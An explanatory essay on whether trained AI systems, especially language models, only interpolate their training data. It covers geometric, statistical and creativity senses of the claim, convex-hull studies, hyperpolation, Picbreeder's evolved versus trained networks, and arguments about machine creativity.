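# Are Trained AI Systems Limited to Interpolating Their Training Data?

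## What does it mean to say that AI only interpolates its training data?

Interpolation means estimating a value that lies between known values, and extrapolation means estimating a value that lies beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can interpolate the temperature at one. Estimating the temperature at midnight from the same two readings is extrapolation, and is less reliable. Machine learning researchers use the two words to describe how a trained system handles a case that was not among its training examples. A common view is that such systems only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between the examples and go wrong beyond them. If this is true of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, it seems to limit what they can contribute to science, mathematics or art.

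Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, base an account of machine creativity on this view. They quote a recent textbook's claim that neural networks interpolate well within the space of their training but "do not extrapolate well outside it". Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make the stronger claim that a language model cannot generate valid scientific data for a task outside the region that its training examples enclose. People who make such claims use "interpolate" in at least four senses, and evidence against the claim in one sense may not count against it in the others.

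### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers start with a model whose weights are random and a huge collection of text. At each position in the text, the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30, while a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The program then calculates which tiny change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch of text.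 This stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. Companies then usually train it on demonstrations of good answers, which is still imitative learning because the model learns to reproduce examples. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training program rewards those that succeed.

Training adjusts the weights to capture whatever regularities lower the loss, from spelling to the usual structure of a proof, and no step stores the text itself. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis says neural networks use massive computation in advance to "compress knowledge into some efficient artifact". Models can still reproduce some passages word for word. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reviews attacks that extract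 such passages from language models and concludes that verbatim recall is real but vanishingly rare relative to what the models do overall. It also describes a 2017 experiment in which networks large enough to memorise completely random labels still learned general patterns when the labels were real. So the fact that a network could memorise its training data does not show that it works that way.

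The training distribution is the range of examples used in training, together with how often each kind occurs. For a large language model, it includes enormous amounts of English prose and Python code, and very little in a language with a few hundred speakers. Outsiders can rarely describe it much more precisely than that.

### Four claims that share a word

The geometric claim treats every example as a point in space. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and so a point in a space of 784 dimensions. On the geometric reading, a model handles a new image because the image falls inside the region that the training images enclose. This is interpolation in the strict sense, and it has the great merit that anyone with the data can check it. (Specialists also speak of an "interpolation regime" when a model fits its training data with no error at all, which is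 a separate matter.)

The statistical claim is that a model does well on cases like those it trained on and badly on others. A case can count as interpolation in the geometric sense but not in this one. For example, if a model trained only on the prices of small flats and mansions, a three-bedroom house is unlike any of its examples but lies between them in size. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines the statistical idea exactly. It considers all the models in some class that fit the training data perfectly, and measures how badly the worst of them can do at a distance δ from the data. This "extrapolation uncertainty" is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ, because models that agree on all the training data may disagree anywhere else.

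In conversation, people who say that AI only interpolates its training data usually mean that its outputs only rearrange pieces that were already there. This loose sense of interpolation doesn't specify how large the pieces are. A sonnet rearranges words and a proof rearranges symbols, so with small enough pieces every human work is a recombination too. Blending two inputs also need not produce a blend of their outputs. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers blended the internal numerical codes for two inputs and fed the result to open models such as Llama and Gemma. If the models simply interpolated, the resulting probabilities should have fallen between those for the two original inputs. In about 20% of cases, they departed from that pattern by more than simple interpolation could explain.

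Finally, the claim can be about creativity. Budd and Scarfe report that Hassabis described three tiers at an MIT panel in 2023: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. (They themselves rely on the philosopher Margaret Boden's categories of combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity.) Go illustrates the upper two tiers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo found strong new strategies within the rules of the game. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis's test for something higher is whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go. He also offers a test from physics, which is whether a system trained on nothing later than 1910 would arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His answer for AI systems at the time he spoke was "clearly no".

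Hassabis's "extrapolation" has little to do with geometric extrapolation. An ordinary new photograph of a cat may lie far outside the region that a network's training photographs enclose, but people wouldn't call the network creative for recognising it.

### Does a new case lie inside the training data?

The convex hull of a set of points is the region they enclose. In one dimension, it is the interval from the smallest number to the largest. In two dimensions, if the points are nails in a board, the hull is everything inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point belongs to the hull of the training data if it is a weighted average of the training points, with no negative weights and with weights that add up to 1.

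In one dimension, a small training set can enclose most new points. If N training points and one new point are drawn at random from the same range, the new point falls outside the training data only if it is the smallest or largest of all N + 1, which has probability 2/(N + 1). With 99 training points, a new point has a 98% chance of falling inside.

High dimensions are different because there are many more ways to be outside the hull. A point lies outside exactly when it goes further than every training point in some direction. A line has only two directions, up and down. A space with thousands of dimensions has infinitely many (every way of adding and subtracting pixel values is one), and a new image is outside the hull if it goes further than every training image in just one of them.

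Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this into an attack on the common view. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 as d grows if N is larger than

2^(d/2) / d

and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100 the sum is short: 2^50 is about 1.13 × 10^15, and dividing by 100 leaves about 1.1 × 10^13, or eleven trillion examples. A small colour image from the standard CIFAR collection has 3,072 dimensions, and one from ImageNet, a larger collection, has 150,528.

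The formula 2^(d/2) greatly underestimates how many examples interpolation requires. It answers a related question, roughly how many points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) proves that when the number of points N grows like (d/2x)^(d/2), the hull fills a fraction e^(−x) of the ball. Filling half the ball requires x = 0.693, which at d = 100 gives about 72^50, or 10^93, examples. That is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Correcting the error therefore strengthens the conclusion that Balestriero and colleagues drew.

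They also counted how many real test images fell inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections (MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR and ImageNet), using first a few pixels from the centre of each picture and then more. The share inside the hull dropped roughly exponentially with the number of pixels and became negligible long before the images were complete. The largest patches had 147 dimensions, less than 1% of the number in a full ImageNet picture.

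New cases might lie between the old ones in the features that a network computes from its input, layer by layer, even if they don't in the raw pixels. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a trained image network, ResNet-18, computes for each picture, chose 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and repeated their count.

| Test images inside the training hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
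|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000 training images) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (50,000) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (1 million) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With just 30 of the 512 features, almost everything is already outside the hull. The table is also a rough check on the two formulas, although features are not drawn uniformly from a ball. At d = 30, the 2^(d/2)/d rule requires only about 1,100 examples, so 50,000 should have been ample. The formula of Bonnet and colleagues requires about 10^20 to enclose half the ball, which fits the near-absence of points inside the hull much better.

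*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* reports the same pattern for the 64 features in the last hidden layer of another ResNet, where test images again fall well outside the hull. It proposes accepting this and describing the model as extrapolating "within the specific scope defined by the training data". That description is sensible, but it concedes most of the statistical claim, even though the results count against the geometric one.

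### Interpolation along a curved surface

Defenders of interpolation have a better reply, that a new point can be outside the hull of the training data and still lie between training points. If a hundred training points are spaced around a circle, their hull is the hundred-sided polygon made by joining neighbours with straight lines. Any new point on the circle lies slightly outside one of the polygon's sides, so it counts as extrapolation, however many training points there are. Yet it still lies between two training points along the circle.

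According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as photographs lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface within the vast space of possible pixel values. Similarly, the world's mobile phones lie close to the Earth's surface, although it takes three coordinates to write down their positions. François Chollet, a researcher known for his work on measuring machine intelligence, argued that the relevant kind of interpolation is along that low-dimensional surface.

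Balestriero and colleagues also responded to this objection, using simulated data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The sample needed to enclose new points still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. This result is correct about hulls, but it probably doesn't answer Chollet, who argued that flat hulls are the wrong thing to measure.

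Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to measure interpolation using only the information a network needs to classify images. He trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and froze them. He then trained a second network to compress the activity of the last layer before the answer, 128 numbers per image, to 2, 4, 8 or 16 values and reconstruct it. If the classifier works as well on the reconstructed activity as on the original, the compressed values contain everything the classification needs. Eight values were enough, and sometimes four. In that compressed space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 16 values, about half did. More accurate classifiers needed fewer values.

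The same kind of network therefore extrapolates in one space and interpolates in another. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, which is hard to dispute on the evidence. But the geometric claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies the space, and a learned compression can bend a space until new cases fall between old ones. The results with four or eight dimensions also may not carry over to language models. A classifier with ten possible answers has little to distinguish in its last layer, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and so few dimensions are unlikely to be enough for that.

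Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result concerns which test images the classifier got wrong. At 16 dimensions, half the test images lay inside the hull and half outside, so he could compare errors between the two groups. An image's distance from its nearest training image predicted errors much better than whether it lay inside the hull, which was an unreliable predictor. The classifier was more likely to get an image wrong the greater this distance was, both inside and outside the hull. This is evidence for the statistical claim, at least for small image classifiers, and suggests that the hull is a distraction.

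### The curve-fitting argument

For language models, the best-known recent statement of the case comes from Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early language model in 2018 and teaches the fast.ai course on deep learning. He made it in March 2026 on Machine Learning Street Talk, Scarfe's podcast. Howard knows the tools well, since a model types about 90% of his new code. He starts with a curve drawn through points on a sheet of paper. The curve is reliable within the range of the points, but past the last one it veers off in an arbitrary direction because there are no points to constrain it. He argues that a language model is the same kind of object in vastly more dimensions, so it cannot be expected to work well outside the area its data cover.

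His own research deals with things nobody has built before, and several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to missing the most basic premises of the discussion. He thinks this happens when the conversation leaves the training distribution. He does not dispute that models are good at combining things, but he classes the results as interpolation, including a C compiler that Claude wrote.

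The premise about curve fitting is literally true. Freeborn shows this with a network of only 697 weights, trained on 262,144 sampled points to reproduce a hilly landscape. The learned landscape is made of small flat facets joined at their edges. Larger networks of the same type have more facets in more dimensions, and everything they learn is an arrangement of those facets.

Howard's claim that a fitted curve goes wild outside its data needs more support, because it depends on the kind of curve. Polynomials do behave this way. The cubic x − x³/6 follows a sine wave closely near zero. At x = 1 it gives 0.833, where the true value is 0.841, but at x = 10 it gives −157, while the sine always stays between −1 and 1. Neural networks with high-dimensional inputs often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that, across many datasets and many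 ways of moving away from them, predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier of ten equally common digits would be 10% for each. A prediction that ignores its input still contains no knowledge of the case, but this is a different kind of failure from a polynomial's extreme values.

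Language models complicate the question further because they can receive new data in the prompt. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports a test in which a model was given a few points from a bell-shaped Gaussian curve and had to predict the curve's value at inputs far outside their range. It correctly predicted values close to zero, which a Gaussian approaches far from its centre. A curve fitted to the same points without assuming a Gaussian shape need not have done so. The model apparently recognised the type of curve. Bell curves are common in textbooks, so Howard could fairly reply that the recognition was itself interpolation. But that interpolation was among kinds of problem, and it led to correct extrapolation in this one, so a limit on a model's training does not necessarily impose the same limit on the answers it can reach.

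Howard concedes that nobody yet knows how far interpolation can go, because the training distribution is so big and there are so many ways to interpolate within it. If interpolating across most of what people have written can produce a new theorem or a new drug, then saying that AI "only interpolates" describes how it works but sets no known limit on what it can achieve.

### A diagnosis that comes after the failure

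Critics of the view have pointed out another weakness in Howard's daily observation. If "inside the distribution" covers everything anyone has written, plus anything one can make by recombining those texts at any level of abstraction, it is unclear what would count as outside. People can then call a task inside the distribution if the model succeeds and outside if it fails, which explains neither result unless they can say beforehand which tasks will fail.

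Failures can also have other causes. Some programmers who use the models every day find that stupid answers come mostly from missing context, such as which approaches have already failed or why the obvious design won't work. When they include all of this in the prompt, the quality recovers, even though the model's weights and training distribution haven't changed. Either missing context or a limit to interpolation could explain Howard's cases, in which he is working on something new and the model keeps returning a familiar design that only looks similar.

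The objection does not apply to the statistical claim itself, because Bonnasse-Gahot's distances can be measured before anyone looks at the classifier's answers, and they predict its errors. He could measure them because his training sets were small and public. Nobody outside the companies can compute the distance from a research question to the nearest passage in a commercial model's training data, and the right way to measure distance between ideas is not obvious.

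Kimuya and colleagues specify in advance that a task lies beyond the "novelty horizon" if it falls outside the convex hull of the training data, needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not encode, or depends on information from after the training cutoff. Their test case is a short circuit across a diode, measured in their own laboratory. They asked a language model to write scripts that would generate such measurements, first given only the basic circuit values and then given the full experimental procedure. Both attempts failed. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit's behaviour is still simple. The generated voltage, current and resistance agreed with one another to within about 10^−17 ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real data, where separate sensors produce separate errors.

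The failure is real, but it is weak evidence for a horizon. The paper places the ordinary Ohm's law inside the hull because textbooks are full of it, and the short circuit outside because the combination is rare. That is a judgement about frequency, so it restates the statistical claim in geometric terms. The experiment also meets all three of the paper's conditions at once, so its failure cannot show which of them matters. Any script will produce perfect agreement if it computes one column from the other two and adds no noise, and a hurried human programmer might take the same shortcut.

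To test this claim fairly, researchers would have to specify what a model was trained on, choose cases that differ from that data by a known amount, and only then look at the model's answers.

### Hyperpolation

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" leave out the most interesting case. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) divides what Balestriero and colleagues call extrapolation into two kinds. If all the known points lie on a line within a plane, predicting at a new point between them is interpolation, predicting further along the line is extrapolation, and predicting off the line is hyperpolation. More generally, if the weights in the weighted average can be negative or larger than 1 but still add up to 1, the points one can reach form the affine hull, an endless flat space through the data. Hyperpolation is prediction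 outside that space.

It sounds impossible to say anything about a direction in which there are no data, but his main example shows that it can be done. Imagine scientists who can measure the height of a surface only along one straight line, where y = −20. They find that the heights follow the formula

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400)

The number 400 is 20 squared. Replacing 400 with y² gives cos √(x² + y²), where the square root is the distance from the origin. The graph of this new formula is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pond, and the original curve is the slice through it at y = 20.

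The ripple also predicts heights off the line. Take the point x = 15, y = 0, which is twenty units from the nearest measurement. The most cautious guess is to copy the height measured there, at x = 15 on the line, which is cos 25, or 0.99. The ripple predicts cos 15, or −0.76. Infinitely many other surfaces pass through the same curve, so the data can't rule them out. The reason to favour the ripple is that its formula is simpler than the formula for the slice, which contains an unexplained 400. Ord conjectures that the ripple is the best answer available, apart from its mirror image on the other side of the line.

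A well-known failure of neural networks seems to be of this kind. Freeborn describes an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network handled new even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. If the network receives numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0, so the last digit never varies in training and every odd number lies in a direction the data do not explore. A person sees "return the input" as the simpler overall rule.

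Ord suggests that weakness at hyperpolation limits the creativity of generative models. His examples of hyperpolation include quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry, which he thinks opened new directions in the space of ideas. As evidence of the weakness, he pointed in 2024 to the apparent absence of any new result in mathematics or science from a general-purpose model. Such models now produce new results, so that evidence no longer holds. Hyperpolation as he defines it is also impossible when there are more training points than dimensions and the points do not all lie in a flat slice, because their affine hull is then the entire space. Ord therefore extends the idea to curved surfaces, but this still leaves the question of which surface to use.

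Ord also describes systems that already hyperpolate well. A model that turns a photograph into a short video has to predict pixels at later times from a single moment, which means extending the photograph into the dimension of time. It can do this because it was trained on thousands of films, each an example of how a still image continues over time. Such a model has learned how to generalise from a picture, whereas an ordinary classifier learns one particular generalisation. He supposes that the model does this mostly by interpolating and extrapolating among its training films.

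Evolution is his example of a process that goes further without such lessons. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and nothing about the organisms that existed could have suggested eyes or wings. Mutation could still produce them through a series of small changes to the genetic code, because the environment tested every change and the organisms that did better left more offspring.

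## What do Scarfe and Budd argue about creativity?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe also look to evolution to explain how new things come about. Their main evidence is a website where people bred pictures, choosing the parents of each generation by eye. Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, and Scarfe started from quite different positions and spent about two years on the essay. They write that the breakthrough came in August 2025, when they read a paper about the neural networks behind those pictures.

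The essay ranges widely, from chess to radiology, but its main argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasoning that copes with situations nobody anticipated needs creativity.
2. Creativity needs phylogenetic understanding, which means grasping how an idea grew out of earlier ideas well enough to extend it.
3. Language models compress their training data by interpolating between its patterns, without phylogenetic understanding.
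4. So the novelty in their output is recombination, at best "quasi-creativity", and they will not know what to do when they have nothing similar to copy.

They use "interpolating" in the loose sense, so the results about convex hulls don't bear on the argument either way.

### Reasoning in unfamiliar territory

The first premise starts from Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition a calculator is not intelligent, because it never acquires a new skill. Budd and Scarfe use the term "strong reasoning" for composing new models on the fly to handle something new. They connect this with the standard definition of creativity in psychology, under which a work is creative if it is original and effective. A solution to a truly new problem has to be original, because there is nothing to copy, and it has to be effective to count as a solution.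 The premise is therefore nearly true by definition. It is also rather modest, since a plumber who improvises a fix for an odd leak is creative by this standard.

Mark Runco, who studies creativity, thinks the standard definition is too easy for machines to meet. He adds two requirements, authenticity and intent, and concludes that AI has only "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe reject the intent requirement. In 1945 the engineer Percy Spencer noticed that a chocolate bar had melted in his pocket while he stood near some radar equipment. He had not planned an experiment, but he understood what the melted chocolate meant and went on to invent the microwave oven.

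Scarfe and Budd keep part of the first requirement, that a creative idea must originate in its creator. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by luck could never do it again, whereas Spencer would have had the same idea if the chocolate had melted on another day. They care whether a process systematically produces that sort of result. This test seems sensible, and one could apply it to a language model by asking it for new ideas many times and counting the good ones. They instead consider what the model understands.

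### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Everyone borrows, including Shakespeare and Newton, so Scarfe and Budd need a way to tell good borrowing from bad to support their second premise. They think that ideas, like species, have phylogenies, or lines of descent. In their view, people are inspired when they understand the phylogeny of what they borrow and deliberately extend it, and derivative when they piece existing material together with little input of their own, with a photocopier as the extreme case.

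They combine this distinction with three categories from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within what Boden called a conceptual space, a domain with its own ideas and methods, such as chess or tonal music. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Boden thought exploration accounted for many creative achievements, and she noted that Nobel Prizes are awarded more for ingenious problem-solving than for scientific revolutions.

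Budd and Scarfe match each category of creativity to a level of understanding. Surface-level understanding supports only combination. A forger who understands the *Mona Lisa* only as paint on canvas may copy it perfectly but be hopeless at painting a new portrait. Understanding a domain supports exploration. Transformation requires understanding tools apart from their usual purposes, as the engineers in the film *Apollo 13* do when they have to fit a square peg into a round hole using only what is on board the spacecraft.

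The categories are not sharp. Budd and Scarfe concede that people can disagree about whether something is a new domain or a new possibility within an old one, and Boden herself thought that a graphics program Karl Sims wrote in 1991 was, on the face of it, transformational. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who works on open-ended search, commented on a draft that the first two kinds find a new location in the existing space, while the third is about "adding new dimensions to the universe". His description of the third kind is close to Ord's hyperpolation.

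Because of this vagueness, Budd and Scarfe prefer to ask how deep a system's understanding was when it produced something surprising. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish a functionalist perspective on creativity, which looks at the observable characteristics of what a system produces, from an ontological one, which concerns the nature of the system itself. Phylogenetic understanding belongs to the ontological perspective. Nobody can determine it from a poem or a proof, so Budd and Scarfe's argument needs a case where the system's internal workings can be examined.

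### Breeding a skull

That case comes from Picbreeder, the website that Stanley and colleagues ran. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The site made small random changes to produce the next generation, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from, so the pictures formed a family tree.

Each picture came from its own small neural network. The network takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance d from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. The networks started simple, and an algorithm called NEAT made the random changes, adjusting connection strengths and occasionally adding a neuron or connection. Some neurons computed unusual functions, such as a bell-shaped curve of x. This curve has the same value at x = −3 and x = 3, so anything the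 network builds on it alone is symmetric from left to right.

One line of descent led to a skull, although the visitors who started it were not trying to make one. Left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations. Somebody liked the pattern and kept it, and its descendants inherited the symmetry. A face-like shape with eyes and a mouth appeared later, followed by the skull.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, asked whether this history had affected the network. They rewrote the evolved skull network in a standard layered form that does exactly the same computation. Then they took the same architecture with fresh random weights and trained it on the finished picture by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps. The second network learned to draw a skull that looks identical to the evolved network's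 skull.

Each neuron has an activity level at every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, all 12 inner layers show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides of the picture match only at the output.

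They then varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while every weight they tried in the trained network only distorted the skull. They illustrated both networks with sweeps that showed them at their best, and published the full set. To check whether the trained network was just as orderly in some less obvious way, with each feature spread over many neurons, they also moved the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull still fell apart, while the evolved network's skull varied in meaningful ways.

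Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. Information that belongs together, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the face, is split into disconnected pieces (fractured), and features that should be independent affect one another (entangled). They compare this to spaghetti code, a program full of copied and pasted fragments. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

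Changing a single weight in the evolved network produces a new skull with an open jaw, while the trained network is useful only for drawing the skull it already draws. From this, Budd and Scarfe conclude that the evolved network is better because its users respected the pictures' phylogeny, developing each picture from an earlier one. They also conclude that language models, which developers also train by gradient descent on finished products, have the same defect as the trained network.

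### An unfair comparison

Budd and Scarfe admit that the experiment "wasn't exactly fair". A network trained to draw only one picture can succeed by memorising it, without learning anything general about skulls. They add that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, do learn interesting representations when trained on more images than they can memorise. They still consider Picbreeder's representations far better.

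The admission weakens the argument more than Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model, like the diffusion model, trains on far more data than it can store. They wonder what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions. The network might at some point unify its representations and start treating skulls as symmetrical, or it might just add more fragments. They leave the experiment to others, and they avoid claiming that gradient descent always produces fractured representations. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that gradient descent isn't the only cause. When they ran NEAT with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no human users, it also produced bloated networks.

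Kumar and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that more data will solve the problem. The frontier of any subject has little data by definition, so fractured representations should persist longest there. They also point out that a network can fill a gap between examples well if it can apply a general principle from elsewhere, but badly if it has stored that principle in fragments. On this account, the trouble with language models would be that they interpolate using poor representations, not that they interpolate at all.

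Two groups have since tested whether good representations need a history like the skull's. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised the other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. The result was partly orderly, with a striking tendency towards left-right symmetry. They also cut an ordinary trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others. This left clearer and more symmetrical patterns, while other ways of cutting the network to the same size did not. The method worked best at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. Gradient descent can therefore find some of this order, but only under narrow conditions.

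The more important result comes from a team that includes Stanley himself. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained one network to draw Picbreeder's butterfly while a second network tried to squeeze the first one's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck and reconstruct it. The first network minimised

total loss = drawing error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. It starts at zero, so that the network can begin to learn the picture, and then rises. Activity that follows a simple pattern is easier to compress, so the network has a reason to become regular inside. It drew almost the same butterfly as a network without this pressure, and its internal patterns respected the butterfly's structure much better.

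Interpreting pictures of neurons takes judgement, so Sheppard and colleagues also used a task with a clear score, division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours). A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned its training problems in under 1,000 steps but got almost every new problem wrong until about 79,000 steps, when it suddenly generalised. Adding the second network cut the typical number of steps needed to generalise by a factor of about 12.

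These results cast doubt on the second premise. The new butterfly network has no ancestors, and no human user noticed symmetry along the way and decided to keep it. If a penalty term during training can produce orderly representations, a history of stepping stones is only one way to get them. The ordinary transformer also eventually reached a general solution without the second network. Sheppard and colleagues have shown that their networks are more regular and generalise sooner, but not that they are more creative.

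It is also unclear how much human taste contributed to the original result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a replica of Picbreeder in which the parent images are chosen by vision-language models, which can take images as input, rather than by people. The replica is meant to recreate the conditions that made open-ended discovery possible on the original site, so that researchers can vary them one at a time.

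### Signs of fracture in language models

All these networks are tiny. For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on evidence of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. A model with a single procedure for adding would give the same answer to both questions. In April 2025 GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to follow almost the same instruction for the words of a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

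Kumar and colleagues tried each text question only three times, on models that companies have long since replaced. A bigger problem is that it is unclear what would count as evidence against their hypothesis. GPT-4 answers the question about the chickens correctly, and they say this could mean that its arithmetic has become unified, or that it has seen more examples and is still fractured underneath. Their skull example shows that a network can produce the right output and still be fractured. But if mistakes are signs of fracture and correct answers are compatible with it, then a model's behaviour alone can support the hypothesis but never refute it.

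Evidence from inside the models is more useful. Researchers who traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on a rough rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 gives about 92. A model trained on Othello moves had learned to keep track of the board, but it did so with many rules about particular squares rather than the rules of the game. These are good examples of fractured knowledge in a working model, but they don't show how common it is or whether it limits what a model can invent. People also use rough estimates alongside exact methods when they add.

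### Would a perfect language model recite its training data?

Budd and Scarfe give another argument for the third premise, which does not depend on Picbreeder. They argue that a generative model that minimised its training objective perfectly would reproduce its training data, so models produce anything new only because they fall short of that minimum. Budd and Scarfe compare a language model to someone who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and fails. The result would technically be a new book, but writing it would show only a very shallow kind of creativity.

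The mathematics behind this is simple for a language model. Suppose a stretch of text c occurs n(c) times in the training data, and the token t comes next in n(c, t) of those cases. The loss is lowest when the model assigns t the probability

n(c, t) / n(c)

If "once upon a" occurs 100 times in the training data and "time" comes next in 98 of them, the ideal probability of "time" is 0.98. But most passages of a few dozen words occur only once, so the ideal probability of the token that follows them is 1. A model that matched these probabilities perfectly would reproduce the rest of a novel from its training data when given the opening pages.

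However, the training loss depends only on text in the training data. If a prompt isn't in that data, the model's answer to it doesn't affect the loss, so a perfect minimiser could respond with gibberish, a copied passage or an excellent new story. The argument works much better for diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Their training adds noise that could in principle turn any picture into any other, so the objective determines the best response to every input, and a perfect model would produce only copies of its training pictures. The paper the essay cites on this point, by Tony Bonnaire and colleagues, is about diffusion models and explains why real training stops short of memorising.

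The comparison with Tolkien also leaves out the regularities a model has to learn to keep its errors as small as they are. Someone reconstructing a million novels from a few notebooks would need to learn a lot about how novels work.

On the essay's own terms, novelty that arises by accident shouldn't count for less. Spencer's melted chocolate was an accident, and so were the mutations that led to eyes and wings. The value of a model's departures from its training data depends on what, if anything, selects the good ones.

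### Four hundred simple rules

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has called language models "N-gram models on steroids". An n-gram rule predicts the next token by looking up which token most often followed the last few in a large collection of text. For example, after "once upon a", it predicts "time". Such a rule clearly understands nothing, so if language models are only a larger version of it, the third premise holds.

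Budd and Scarfe report an experiment by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind that seems to support this. Nguyen assembled just under 400 rules of this general type and compared their predictions with those of two small language models. At least one rule matched the model's prediction 78% of the time for a model with 160 million weights on a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% of the time for a model with 1.4 billion weights on text from Wikipedia.

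Scarfe and Budd caution that, with hundreds of rules to choose from, one can usually find a rule that fits a prediction after the fact. Such a rule describes the prediction but doesn't explain how the model arrived at that rule's answer when other rules disagreed. Nguyen told them in an interview that the model has to do "some kind of negotiation" between the rules, because any fixed rule will break in a new context. Scarfe and Budd also imagine a writer who must take at least four-fifths of their words from a list of the rules' suggestions. They argue that, with some effort, this writer could still produce a creative story.

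A rough calculation supports them. If departures from the rules were independent, a 20-token sentence would follow the rules throughout with a probability of 0.78^20, or about 0.7%. Nearly every sentence would contain at least one choice that none of the rules predicted. So the experiment gives little support to the third premise, and they don't rely on it much. They turn to Kambhampati's point that there are far too many possible n-grams for any model to store, so it has to compress them, and they identify this compression with interpolation and with Boden's combinational creativity. But compression can produce anything from a blurry average to a law of physics, and they need a reason to think that language models produce only the average.

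### Measuring second-hand prose

The essay's most direct evidence about what the models write comes from the Creativity Index, which Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures how hard it is to reconstruct a text from snippets of a very large body of existing text. A text scores higher if it has to be rebuilt from many short snippets rather than a few long ones. Professional writers and historical figures consistently scored higher than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 Chat across several types of writing. Budd and Scarfe take this as empirical evidence that the models' originality is "ultimately combinational".

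The index measures originality of wording, not of ideas. A new theorem in ordinary textbook prose would score badly, and a page of random words would score very well. Human writing also reuses snippets, so the index shows a difference of degree, while the essay's argument requires a difference in kind. Lu and colleagues also found that alignment, the later training that uses people's ratings to make a model helpful and polite, lowered the score significantly. Part of the gap must therefore come from this later training rather than from how a model learns from text.

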